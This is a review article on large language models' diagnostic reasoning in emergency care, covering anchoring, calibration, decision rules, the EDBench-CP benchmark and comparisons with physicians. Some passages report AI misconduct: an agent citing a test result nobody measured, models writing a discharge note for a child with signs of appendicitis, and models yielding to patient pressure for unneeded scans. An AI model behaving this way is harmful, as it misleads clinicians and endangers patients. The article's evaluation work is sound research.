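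McCoy and colleagues applied this to LLMs in *NEJM AI* in 2025, with 750 questions from ten sets of exams, nine of them previously unreleased. They compared the models' answers with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. According to the PcMed Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o (63.9%), o1-preview (58.2%), DeepSeek-R1 (55.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (52.1%). The better models matched or beat students on several exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

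The models chose the ends of the scale too often and tended to miss cases where a finding should have changed nothing. Both errors were more common in models trained to reason. The preprint *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* calls it surprising that o1-preview scored below GPT-4o, since o1-preview usually does better on medical tests. Reasoning training can't be the whole explanation, because o3 is also a reasoning model and scored highest.

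A panel can be wrong, so agreeing with it doesn't show that an answer is correct. On the positive stress test, the 202 attending physicians in Morgan and colleagues' survey gave a median probability of 60%, when the correct figure was no more than 11%. A panel of those doctors would have called the result strong evidence, and a model that correctly treated it as weak evidence would have lost marks. Physicians may also score well partly because they share the panel's training and habits. If panels seldom choose −2 or +2, a cautious candidate can gain marks just by avoiding those answers.

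Still, researchers often have no better comparison, because nobody has measured a likelihood ratio for most combinations of symptoms. Specialists on a panel may also judge findings in their own field better than the surveyed practitioners judged theirs. The scores are good evidence that these models update differently from experienced doctors, but to show that they update worse, researchers need cases where the right answer doesn't depend on opinion.

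### Holding on to a first impression

One way to get such cases is to keep the evidence the same and change something that shouldn't affect the estimate. If the estimate changes anyway, the model has made a mistake, whatever the true probability is. Psychologists call the tendency to stay too close to a starting number or first impression "anchoring".

In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients to test how a model estimates the risk of needing a ventilator within 24 hours. They told the model what its previous estimate for each patient had supposedly been, then asked for a new one. Changing that previous estimate from 10% to 90%, with the same evidence, raised the new estimate by an average of 26 percentage points.

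Taking the earlier estimate into account meant counting the same evidence twice. The model was given measurements from the preceding 24 hours, and the researchers took every snapshot within a day of admission, so it already had the data that a genuine earlier estimate would have been based on. Using an earlier estimate can be sensible when it reflects information that is no longer available.

The same model responded to new evidence in roughly the right way. Its estimates rose with worse breathing measurements and fell with better ones, and stronger evidence moved them further. But strongly worsening measurements added 45 points, while matched improvements subtracted only 26. Some of that difference arises because a low estimate has little room to fall, but an imbalance remained after Zeng and Zhang accounted for this. In an emergency department, a model like this would be slow to lower its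 estimate of a suspected danger after reassuring results, which is safer than the opposite mistake but leads to more scans.

Warning the model that the earlier estimate might be wrong slightly reduced the estimate's influence and made the predictions a little less accurate. These experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small model that was barely better than chance at predicting who would need a ventilator. Seeing their own earlier estimates also increased the average error of seven other models, but the largest of these had only 32 billion parameters. Flagship models might be less influenced by an arbitrary number.

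Large language models seem to be swayed by a patient's opening words. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, progressively longer portions of a conversation between a triage nurse and a patient. After each portion, the model rated how urgently the patient needed care. Removing the opening exchange, where the patient states the main complaint, changed the accuracy of the ratings at every later stage, while removing parts from the middle made almost no difference.

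Three clinicians rated 50 of the same conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the correct rating and 0 is chance, they scored between 0.89 and 0.94, so the conversations contained enough information to get the rating right. The best model scored 0.30, GPT-5.5 0.28 and Claude 0.22. The models could find much of the relevant information. When Srirag and colleagues asked Claude and GPT-5.5 to list warning signs from the later parts, both found more in the more urgent cases, but they didn't use these signs well in the rating. In the four open models, whose internal probabilities the researchers could check, the probability of the correct rating fell as the conversation went on.

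An LLM wrote these 50 conversations from hospital records, so real patients might produce different results. But the models also did poorly on conversations written by clinicians. They did much better when given the completed hospital record, where Claude scored 0.70. Turning on extended reasoning did not remove the problem.

The way someone tells a patient's story can itself anchor a model's diagnosis. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) retold 1,000 exam cases in different voices while keeping the clinical facts. In one case, eight of eleven models diagnosed Pick's disease, a form of dementia, when the voice was clinical. Eight of eleven switched to Lewy body dementia, which is known for causing visual hallucinations, when the voice reflected the patient's culture. Larger models were more accurate, but there was no sign that they anchored less.

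Patients also arrive with theories about what is wrong. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated patients suggested a wrong diagnosis, which lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 39 points but GPT-4o's and Gemini 1.5 Pro's by only 7 to 9. Better models can evidently be harder to mislead in this way. Outside medicine, the evidence is mixed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models anchored less in price negotiations and another in which stronger GPT models kept anchoring on a number even when told to ignore it.

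### Findings that should change little or nothing

Doctors collect many facts that turn out not to matter, such as a mild rash in a patient with chest pain. Zeng and Zhang found that neutral measurements did not change their model's estimates at all. This seems to contradict McCoy and colleagues, whose models overestimated the importance of trivial details, according to ICT Health's *Study*. The results probably differ because an unremarkable blood-oxygen reading is easy to recognise as unimportant, whereas a script concordance question includes a finding that sounds relevant.

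Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, tested this on 1,050 published case reports, which they split into single findings and revealed one at a time. Nine models, from Qwen3-8B to Kimi K2.6, could wait for more findings or choose one of ten diagnoses. The researchers inserted either a repeated finding or a piece of irrelevant text. Neither adds information, so a model should respond the same way to both, but its next response differed in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons.

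Misleading findings did more damage. In 318 cases, Feng and colleagues added a finding that pointed either weakly or strongly towards a wrong diagnosis. The strong version cut final accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points more than the weak one. Some loss of accuracy is reasonable, since a doctor should also take strong contrary evidence seriously, but the models often failed to recover even after receiving all the genuine evidence.

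The order of the findings also mattered. Under Bayes' rule, the same findings should give the same final probability in any order. When Feng and colleagues shuffled the early findings, between 29% and 53% of outcomes changed. The models gave very similar probabilities once they had received the same evidence, so much of the instability came from when they answered. No physicians took this test, and doctors are sensitive to order too.

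### How far to trust a stated probability

A hospital could use a model's probabilities with a testing threshold only if those probabilities were *calibrated*, meaning that diagnoses the model rates at 80% are right about 80% of the time. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) checked this for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol in September 2026. On 915 difficult published cases with four possible diagnoses each, the model gave its chosen answer an average probability of 90.8% and was right 82.4% of the time.

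The gap was wider on a set of exam questions, where GPT-6 Sol's confidence was 97.3% and its accuracy was 82.7%. But 162 of those questions had no answer, and the correct response was to say so. GPT-6 Sol did this for only 8.6% of them, which accounts for roughly 150 of its 237 errors, so its confidence on ordinary questions was much closer to its accuracy. Failing to say that a question has no answer is still a serious fault, because an emergency patient's early findings often don't point to any one diagnosis.

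An overestimate of eight points matters for a rule-out, because the doctor has to tell a 1% risk from a 5% risk. These tests also checked only the probability of the answer the model chose, so they can't show whether "1%" for an aortic dissection means one in a hundred. *DDX-TRACE* (2026) asked models to spread probability over four diagnoses, and several put a substantial share on clinically unacceptable ones, which gives some reason to doubt such estimates.

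More reasoning doesn't reliably improve calibration. It barely changed GPT-6 Sol's, and in Feng and colleagues' test, thinking mode made calibration worse in all seven models they tried it on. For Qwen3.8-27B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 31 to 74 points. With thinking on, the models answered after seeing less evidence, so we would expect lower accuracy, but their confidence should have dropped too.

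### Doing the arithmetic outside the model

LLMs can do the calculation but often don't, so a developer can have ordinary software do it instead. In MAI-DxO, a model tracks its own probabilities, whereas *MedClarify* (2026) describes an agent that uses an LLM to judge the evidence, then combines each answer from the patient with the previous probabilities by Bayes' rule. Its developers chose this because an LLM that produces new confidence scores each time tends to fix on the same few striking details and lose track of its earlier reasoning.

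Bayes' rule can give confident wrong answers when observations repeat the same mistakes, because simply multiplying the probabilities counts each repetition as new evidence. *BayesPath* (2026) reports this problem in an agent that examines microscope slides one area at a time. On one task, an LLM that combined its own observations was right 33.9% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities by Bayes' rule gave the right answer 30.9% of the time, with an average confidence of 99.6% whether the answer was right or wrong. A version that corrected for unreliable observations reached 69.8%. The LLM was still less accurate than that version when asked to keep a running probability, even with a warning about repeated mistakes.

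Breathlessness and a low oxygen level each make a pulmonary embolism more likely, but they often occur together because one problem in the lungs causes both. A doctor or program that multiplies in a separate likelihood ratio for each will overestimate the probability of an embolism.

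## Ruling out dangerous causes and deciding when to stop

To decide when a dangerous cause is unlikely enough to drop, emergency doctors mostly use decision rules and rarely calculate likelihood ratios at the bedside. These rules turn a few findings into a score or a yes-or-no answer. A model doing the same job must apply the rule correctly, identify any missing findings the rule needs, and account for dangerous causes the rule doesn't cover.

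### A chest-pain rule-out

To rule out a heart attack, doctors usually combine an ECG and repeated troponin tests with a risk score. A common choice is HEART (history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin). According to *HEART Score Distribution and Association with In-Hospital Management and Outcomes*, each item earns 0, 1 or 2 points, and the total puts the patient at low risk (0 to 3), moderate risk (4 to 6) or high risk (7 to 10). The table shows the score for the 58-year-old man with sudden chest pain, using his first troponin result.

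| Item | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | His score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | At most one typical feature | Two typical features | All three | 0 |
| ECG | Normal | Minor changes | Clear signs of poor blood supply | 0 |
| Age | Under 45 | 45 to 64 | 65 or over | 1 |
| Risk factors | None | One or two | Three or more, or known artery disease | 1 |
| Troponin | Below the upper limit | One to three times the limit | Three times the limit or more | 0 |

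The typical features are pain in the centre of the chest, pain brought on by exertion or emotion, and pain eased by rest or nitrates. *Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out* scores the history this way, though doctors used their own judgement in the original version of HEART. The troponin bands are those in *Hospital Admission Despite Low-Risk History, Electrocardiogram, Age, Risk factors, and Troponin (HEART)*.

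The man's total of 2 puts him at low risk. According to *HEART Score Agreement Between Attending and Resident Emergency Medicine Physicians*, doctors consider a patient who scores 3 or less safe to send home without a stress test. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cost Savings from Emergency Department Chest Pain Patient Evaluation* reports that HEART has a sensitivity of about 96% for major cardiac events but a specificity of only about 50%. It therefore misses few patients who have such an event, but about half of the patients who don't have one still score too high for a quick discharge.

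HEART predicts only cardiac events. This man's pain scored no points because it was not typical of a heart attack, but it was sudden and spread to his back, which is why the doctor suspected a torn aorta. A model that relied on the score alone and did not order CT angiography could send home a patient with a torn aorta.

When suspicion of pulmonary embolism is very low, doctors can skip even the D-dimer test if the patient meets all eight of the Pulmonary Embolism Rule-out Criteria (PERC). This man can't skip it on that basis, because one of the criteria is being under 50. *Guidelines for the Initial Assessment of Respiratory Distress in the Emergency Department* advises doctors to complete whichever strategy they choose, because stopping halfway loses the safety researchers found when they tested the full strategy.

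### Real patients, with results on request

In November 2026, Wu and colleagues tested how well LLMs carry out a workup like this on real patient cases. Their gated environment, EDBench-CP, draws on 9,302 chest-pain visits to one Boston hospital. About one patient in six had a time-critical main diagnosis, meaning one of the five cannot-miss causes of sudden chest pain, though none had cardiac tamponade.

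The agent can request past illnesses, examination findings and vital signs for free. An ECG costs $15, a chest X-ray $33, a blood draw $45, an echocardiogram $197 and CT angiography $281, in line with Medicare's payment rates. The agent's instructions are to exclude the dangerous causes, to prefer cheap tests that separate the leading diagnoses, and to answer "non-cardiac chest pain" if it has reasonably excluded the dangerous causes and found nothing else.

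When it is ready, the agent writes a main diagnosis and any secondary ones in its own words. Another LLM, Claude Sonnet 5.5, compares this list with the discharge diagnosis.

| Score | What the agent's list contains |
|---|---|
| 5 | The cause of the chest pain as the main diagnosis, and the relevant secondary diagnoses |
| 4 | The cause as the main diagnosis, with thin coverage of the rest |
| 3 | The cause only as a secondary diagnosis, or a closely related type of the disease |
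| 2 | A wrong main diagnosis that would lead to similar emergency care |
| 1 | A wrong main diagnosis that would lead to different care, or no mention of a time-critical disease the patient had |

Scores of 4 and 5 count as correct. The *dangerous-miss rate* is the share of patients with a time-critical diagnosis whose list scored 1 or 2. SDBench doesn't report these misses separately.

To calibrate the judge, an emergency physician scored 400 of the lists on the same scale. An earlier judge with a different rubric had scored 0.32 points lower than the physician on average. After Wu and colleagues revised the rubric, the average gap fell to 0.03 points. But the judge still matched the physician's score only half the time, and it was off by two points or more in 20% of cases, up from 13.5% before the revision. Answers counted as correct 58.5% of the time by the physician's scores and 54.8%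 by the judge's. The dangerous-miss rates were closer, at 29.5% and 27.3%, so the miss rate is the more trustworthy measure.

### Accuracy and safety rank the models differently

Wu and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 400 of the visits. In 139 of these, the patient had a time-critical diagnosis. The table shows the results for agents that received only text.

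| Model | Average score (of 5) | Time-critical diagnoses missed | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.33 | 30.2% | $105 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.25 | 24.5% | $374 |
| Hulu-Med-30A3 (medical) | 3.08 | 25.9% | $420 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 3.03 | 34.5% | $332 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.98 | 35.3% | $341 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2.97 | 39.6% | $328 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.91 | 37.4% | $425 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.86 | 40.3% | $419 |
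| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.82 | 36.0% | $389 |
| Lingshu-32B (medical) | 2.73 | 45.3% | $326 |

The best model by average score, Qwen3.8-27B, was right about half the time and was by far the cheapest. But it missed 42 of the 139 dangerous diagnoses, eight more than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Chance may explain some of this small difference. Still, anyone choosing by average score would have picked a model that ranked third at catching dangerous diagnoses.

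Part of the reason is that a model can raise its average score in ways that have little to do with safety. The two leading models were about equally accurate, but Qwen3.8-27B had the higher average because it listed secondary diagnoses more fully, which earned it more 5s. Harmless cases also count as much as dangerous ones in the average. Qwen3.8-27B did better on patients whose chest pain never got a specific explanation (3.46 against 3.00), while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did better on pulmonary embolism (4.15 against 3.80).

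A more accurate model can miss more dangerous conditions. In an invented example, 16 of 100 patients have a dangerous condition. One model gets 60 of the 84 harmless cases and 6 of the 16 dangerous ones right, for an accuracy of 66%. Another gets 50 harmless and 12 dangerous cases right, for 62%. The first misses ten dangerous conditions and the second misses four. Dangerous diagnoses made up 35% of the 400 test cases but only 16% of all 9,302 visits, so accuracy would be an even worse measure of safety on the full set.

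### Choosing the wrong tests or misreading the right ones

A low score could mean that an agent ordered the wrong tests, or that it ordered the right ones and misread them. To separate these problems, Wu and colleagues ran each model under two further conditions. In the *blind* condition the model had to diagnose from the triage record and history alone. In the *oracle* condition it received every recorded result at once. The usual, gated score generally falls between the two, and its position shows how much of the available improvement the agent achieved by choosing its own tests:

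share of the gain = (gated − blind) / (oracle − blind)

Suppose a model scores 2.0 blind and 4.0 with all the evidence (the oracle score). If it scores 3.5 when it chooses its own tests (the gated score), it gains 1.5 of the 2 available points, or 75%. A second model with the same blind and oracle scores but a gated score of 2.5 gains only 25%. Both models interpret a full record equally well, so the second model's lower gated score comes from how it chooses tests.

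Qwen3.8-27B achieved 74% of the possible gain, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B 64% and Gemma-4-31B only 27%, even though Gemma did about as well as the best models when given all the evidence (the oracle condition). A model can achieve a high share of the gain and still usually be wrong. For example, a model that scores 2.0 blind, 2.36 gated and 2.4 with all the evidence has achieved 90% of the gain. The oracle scores may also be too low, because models could write only two sentences of reasoning before answering in that condition. If so, the true shares are smaller.

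Gemma spent 98% of what it would have cost to order every recorded test once, so underspending wasn't its problem. Lingshu-32B looked at more of the available kinds of evidence than any other model and scored lowest. Most models' median spending was close to $341 whatever disease the patient had, and $341 is exactly the price of an ECG, one blood draw and CT angiography. That looks more like a fixed routine than a workup fitted to the patient.

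Qwen3.8-27B did adjust its spending, but sometimes in the wrong direction. Its median was $341 for patients with embolism, enough to include the scan, but $193 for the 16 patients with aortic dissection or an aneurysm. In at least half of those 16 cases, it can't have ordered CT angiography, which would have settled the diagnosis.

### How the workups went wrong

One of the patients Qwen3.8-27B misdiagnosed was a 60-year-old woman with kidney failure who had chest pain and a cough. Her troponin was 39 times the upper limit. Kidney failure can keep troponin raised for months, but a heart attack would make it climb, so the agent correctly reasoned that it needed to check whether the level was rising. It then ordered a chest X-ray and never repeated the troponin test. Later it cited a normal result for CK-MB, another marker of heart damage, although nobody had measured it. After spending $93,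 it concluded that she had non-cardiac chest pain. She was having a heart attack, which the same model diagnosed correctly when it received the whole record at once.

The agent wrote down the relevant rule but didn't carry out the step it called for. Across the missed heart attacks, agents looked at about one of the three available troponin results.

More often, agents misinterpreted a single *normal* troponin. Some took it to exclude any heart problem and labelled patients with unstable angina as having non-cardiac pain. Doctors expect a normal troponin in unstable angina, because this dangerous shortage of blood to the heart hasn't yet killed any muscle. Other agents stopped looking once a heart attack seemed unlikely, never ordered CT angiography, and missed embolisms and dissections. Across all ten models, agents diagnosed pulmonary embolism correctly in 84% of the workups that included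 the scan and 44% of those that didn't.

A correct diagnosis can also come from luck. In one case, a 62-year-old man had an aortic dissection, a tear in the aorta's wall. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B estimated his risk of pulmonary embolism with the Wells score and correctly chose a D-dimer test. The result was high, so the model ordered CT angiography to look for a clot, and the scan happened to show the tear. In that run the model could see the ECG tracing. When it had only the ECG machine's written report, which suggested an old heart attack, it investigated that possibility, never ordered the scan, and diagnosed muscle pain.

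Several agents kept ordering a test after the environment had reported that no result existed. Hulu-Med-30A3 was the worst, with 60% of its requests returning nothing. In runs where it reached the step limit, it had used two-thirds of its steps to reorder missing tests, most often CT angiography. It had a low dangerous-miss rate, but this habit would be unworkable in a hospital. The three medical models as a group reached the step limit more often than the others, so extra medical training seems to have done little to help them stop at the right time.

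Some apparent failures were sensible requests. In 211 of 4,000 workups, agents asked to do something that a doctor might well do but the environment didn't offer, such as waiting to repeat a measurement or calling a specialist.

In 45% of the cases that an agent got wrong while choosing its own tests, the same model was also wrong when given the full record, so better test selection alone could not have corrected them. The most common mistakes were diagnosing a disease the patient didn't have and fixating on one striking finding, such as heart failure or an abnormal blood result.

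### What the benchmark can't show, and how physicians did

The test included only models run on local machines, the largest with 109 billion parameters, and none of the leading closed models. The results are therefore weak evidence of how Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would perform, and those models may miss far fewer dangerous diagnoses.

EDBench-CP also includes only patients whom the hospital admitted, so it can show that an agent ended a sick patient's workup too early, but not whether it would order needless scans for healthy patients.

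Because the environment has no results for tests the hospital never ran, a model that sensibly asks for a repeat troponin may get no result and still be charged for the test. The missing result also gives the model a hint, because it shows that the treating team saw no need for the test. The environment can also help by returning results the model didn't request. Asking for troponin, for example, returns everything from that blood draw, so in one successful workup Qwen3.8-27B saw a high D-dimer, which led it to the embolism.

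Four emergency physicians from a hospital in Hangzhou, China, each worked through a different subset of the same cases. Wu and colleagues discarded 70 of the physicians' 377 attempts, mostly because the physician had submitted an answer within 30 seconds.

| On the remaining 307 cases | Physicians | Qwen3.8-27B, with ECG images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 36.8% | 57.0% |
| Time-critical diagnoses missed | 33.6% (42 of 125) | 24.8% (31 of 125) |
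| Median cost | $613 | $105 |

These figures are weak evidence that the model is safer than a doctor. The physicians read machine translations of American records in an unfamiliar program. Their short Chinese-style diagnoses were then translated back into English, and the judge compared them with American discharge lists. The share of dangerous conditions they missed ranged from 25.6% to 50.0%. One physician missed the dangerous condition in 6 of 23 patients, while the model missed it in 10 of the same 23. The physicians' higher costs partly reflect local practice, since scans are cheap and quick to get at their hospital. The physician who spent the most also missed the fewest dangerous conditions.

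### Stopping too soon

EDBench-CP records when an agent stopped but not whether it had enough evidence. Feng and colleagues measured this with their case reports, which reveal one finding at a time. Three LLMs from different companies marked the earliest point at which the findings fitted only one of ten possible diagnoses. The researchers kept only the cases where all three agreed, and counted any diagnosis before that point as premature, even if it was correct.

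Across seven models, the share of premature diagnoses ranged from 25% to 99% with thinking mode off, and from 94% to nearly 100% with it on. Turning it on also reduced DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy on the cases it answered from 70.5% to 28.5%. This is surprising because reasoning is supposed to help these models, and Feng and colleagues don't establish why it happens. Writing at length about a few findings may make a model more likely to settle on an explanation for them.

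The models' main problem was deciding when to answer, rather than lack of knowledge. Models that waited until the evidence was sufficient gave the right diagnosis an average probability of 70% to 86%. Forcing models to wait until then raised accuracy by 30 to 48 percentage points in cases where they had originally answered too early. Some larger models made the opposite mistake and kept waiting after the answer was clear.

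This test doesn't penalize waiting, whereas an emergency patient may get worse during a delay. The results are good evidence that these models commit too readily, but an emergency department would use a different cutoff, since doctors there often act before they know the exact disease.

Stronger models also commit to an answer when they should not. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from exam questions and told models they could decline to answer. On MedQA, GPT-5.4 still picked a wrong option 64% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 81% of the time. Instructions that stressed safety lowered these rates to 42% and 65%.

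In the same study, models answered too readily on 5% to 36% of patients' obviously urgent questions, but on 73% to 96% of vague questions that seemed harmless. The second range probably overstates the danger. For example, one answer to a patient with shaky hands lost marks because it listed possible causes and interim advice before recommending a doctor's visit, though many people would find that helpful. But dangerous conditions can begin with vague symptoms, so a model that is careful only when a question contains an alarming word is poorly suited to ruling them out.

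In a more worrying example, the models were asked to write notes sending a five-year-old home from the emergency department with antibiotics. The child had a fever, three days of sharp pain in the lower right abdomen and several signs of appendicitis. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied even under the safety instructions, and the models sometimes named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis in the same notes. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. The models that complied had often recognised the danger, so this failure has more to do with obeying the request than with diagnosis, though the risk to the patient is the same.

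A model can also stop looking for other diseases once it has found one. *CLIMB* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 consultations with patients who had two equally serious conditions. The model was about twice as likely to identify the condition whose symptoms came up first as the other one, even though it had instructions not to stop at one.

### Applying a rule when a finding is missing

A decision rule's reliability depends on the findings entered into it. Suppose the 58-year-old's troponin result hasn't come back. His other items add up to 2, so his total could be from 2 to 4, a range that includes both low and moderate risk. A model that treats the missing result as normal will call him low-risk without any evidence about the item that determines his risk category.

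*Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) measured the effect of this shortcut using 1,200 invented emergency cases and six medical calculators, including HEART, PERC and Wells. An LLM read each note and marked every finding as present, absent or unknown. Ordinary software then worked out which scores were still possible and asked a simulated clinician for more information only if the answer could change the patient's category.

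| Method | Correct category | Patients placed in too low a category | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat missing findings as normal | 91.2% | 8.5% | 0.21 |
| Ask about every missing finding | 99.4% | 0.1% | 1.78 |
| Ask only what could change the category | 99.4% | 0.1% | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 working by itself | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.99 |

Claude Opus 5.5 did very well without the special software, though 9.5% of its questions could not have changed the result. It was weaker when the clinician sometimes didn't know the answer or gave a wrong one. It then chose the right category in 83.5% of cases, compared with 87.0% for the software, and settled on a category too early in 2.7%, which the software never did.

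These were tidy notes that another Claude model had written. When Vera Zúñiga examined 584 published case reports, only 52% contained enough information to determine the category, and for HEART only 13% did. A system that produces a HEART score from every note must therefore be guessing some of the inputs. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026), which includes the Alvarado score for appendicitis, also reports that models frequently give a definite judgement when the available findings can't support one.

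A risk category can be misleading even when it is certain. A patient who scores 0 on the first four HEART items will be low-risk whatever the troponin shows, so the software would skip the test. A doctor would still order it, since a troponin at three times the normal limit may mean a heart attack even though the total score is only 2.

Some rules also require a judgement that the patient's record cannot supply. The Wells score gives three points if embolism is more likely than any other explanation, and a total above four makes embolism "likely". *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making* calls this subjective item a notable limitation, because doctors may disagree about it. An LLM that misjudges whether embolism is the most likely cause will therefore get the Wells score wrong, even if it adds the points correctly.

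### Testing and admitting too much

A model can avoid missing dangerous conditions by scanning and admitting nearly everyone. Williams, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations*, found that early models strongly tended to do this. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo the history and examination from real emergency notes and asked whether each patient needed admission. A resident physician answered the same question. The table shows the results for 1,000 typical visits, 238 of which ended in admission.

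| Who decided | Recommended admission | Admissions missed (of 238) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident physician | 230 | 87 | 83% |
| GPT-4-turbo, best instructions | 649 | 6 | 58% |
| GPT-4-turbo, simplest instructions | 805 | 1 | 43% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, simplest instructions | 951 | 1 | 29% |

No hospital could admit 80% of its emergency patients. But accuracy weights an unnecessary night in hospital the same as sending home someone who needed a bed, and the resident missed many more of the patients who needed a bed than either model did. The "right" answer was also whatever the treating doctors had done, and they had seen the patient and the test results. For imaging, GPT-4-turbo was much closer to the resident, with 74% accuracy against 79%.

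The number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss depends on the harm each does. By the usual formula, treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease exceeds harm / (harm + benefit). If treating a sick patient does 19 times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models could take such trade-offs into account when predicting diabetes, using three wordings with each. The model consistently became more willing to raise the alarm as misses became more harmful, and less willing as false alarms did, in only 2 of the 12 combinations. The models tested were versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which are two years old, so newer ones may do better. A hospital would still need to test a model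 before trusting it to follow instructions about acceptable risk.

Unnecessary scans can harm patients. CT angiography for embolism has a specificity of 89% to 98%, according to *The Potential Effect on the Number of Computerized Tomography Pulmonary Angiography*. If doctors scan 1,000 patients and 2% have an embolism, they will find about 20 real clots and 20 to 108 false positives. At best, half of the patients with a positive scan have an embolism, and the rest may take blood thinners they don't need. *YEARS clinical decision rule for diagnosing pulmonary embolism* adds that scans also expose patients to radiation and turn up real clots too small to matter.

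Doctors also overtest. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (2025) cites studies in which 35% to 80% of imaging fell outside clinical standards. *Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases via language model alignment* found that, in records of 100 admissions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered an average of 1.83 imaging studies per patient, compared with 1.41 for clinicians. But Claude's choices were more accurate (58.0% vs. 39.3%), so ordering more imaging than doctors did is not always a mistake.

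With headache, the pressure to overtest often comes from the patient. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models play a doctor treating a 30-year-old with typical migraine symptoms and no warning signs. The models had the guideline, which advises against a scan in such cases. A simulated patient pressed for a CT over ten exchanges, for example by saying they feared a brain tumour or by citing a supposed study. The models gave in 44.0% of the time. Across this scenario and two similar ones, in which patients wanted antibiotics or opioids, individual models ranged from never giving in to always doing so. Newer or larger models weren't consistently firmer.

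Refusing every scan would be no better, because some headaches come from a bleed or an infection. *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* describes a system that assigns each of seven groups of warning signs to a separate agent. With guideline-based instructions, it recognised the signs better than a single model did, and the smallest models improved most. But all 90 test cases were headaches with an underlying cause, so the results can't show how often the system would send someone with an ordinary migraine for a scan.

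## Comparing models with physicians on real emergency records

In 2026, two widely reported studies compared models with physicians on real emergency patients' records. In April, Brodeur and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1 named the right diagnosis more often than two attending physicians. In June, Jakob Kather's group in Germany reported that its agent MIRA outscored two groups of physicians. How far these results apply to emergency doctors in general depends on which physicians took part, what they could find out about the patients, and what counted as a correct answer.

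### Second opinions on 76 patients

Brodeur and colleagues randomly selected 76 patients whom Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston had admitted from its emergency department to a general medical ward or intensive care. o1, GPT-4o and the two physicians read the staff's unedited notes rather than edited vignettes. Each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points: after the nurse's triage assessment, after the emergency doctor's evaluation, and on admission.

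Two other attending physicians read each patient's complete record, including later visits, and agreed on a final diagnosis. They then scored every list on the Bond scale without knowing who had written it. A list succeeded if it scored 4 or 5, meaning it included the correct diagnosis or something very close. The last column of the table shows o1's lead over each physician as a number of patients.

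| Point in care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 | o1's lead (of 76 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% | 9 and 13 |
| Emergency doctor's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% | 8 and 15 |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% | 2 and 9 |

Brodeur and colleagues used software to hide the source of each list by reducing every answer to a bare ranking and spelling out abbreviations. This mostly worked, as one judge answered "can't tell" for 94.4% of the lists and the other for 83.6%. But when the second judge did guess, the guess was right about nine times out of ten (15.2% of all lists). This probably made little difference, because the two judges had to agree on each final score.

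### Was the lead widest at triage?

Brodeur and colleagues emphasise that o1's lead was widest at triage, when doctors know least about the patient. This is unsurprising because, with only a complaint, an age and a few vital signs, making a good list of diagnoses depends heavily on remembering which diseases could fit, and an LLM has read about far more diseases than any one doctor. Later, test results narrow the possibilities for both the model and the doctors. By admission, the notes also contain other doctors' conclusions, so either can score well by agreeing with them.

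The results only partly fit this explanation. Averaged over both physicians, o1 led by 11 patients at triage, 11.5 after the emergency doctor's evaluation and 5.5 at admission. Against Physician 2, its lead was widest after that evaluation. If scarce information were the main cause, we would expect the lead to have shrunk by then, because the first test results and the doctor's notes were available.

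Even the later drop in o1's lead is uncertain. Between triage and admission, the lead fell by seven patients against one physician and by four against the other. The differences were statistically significant at the first two points but not at the third. This doesn't establish that the lead shrank, because equal underlying leads can produce one result that narrowly reaches significance and another that narrowly misses it.

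After the emergency doctor's evaluation, Physician 1 succeeded on seven more patients than Physician 2, a gap almost as large as o1's lead over Physician 1. With a different pair of doctors, o1's lead could have been much larger or disappeared.

### MIRA's simulated emergency department

MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) had a harder task than o1 because it had to collect the evidence itself. It runs mainly on GPT-4o and works inside a simulated hospital record system. It can question a simulated patient, choose tests, prescribe drugs, book procedures and arrange admission. Its developers see it as a "co-pilot" for routine tasks, according to TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026).

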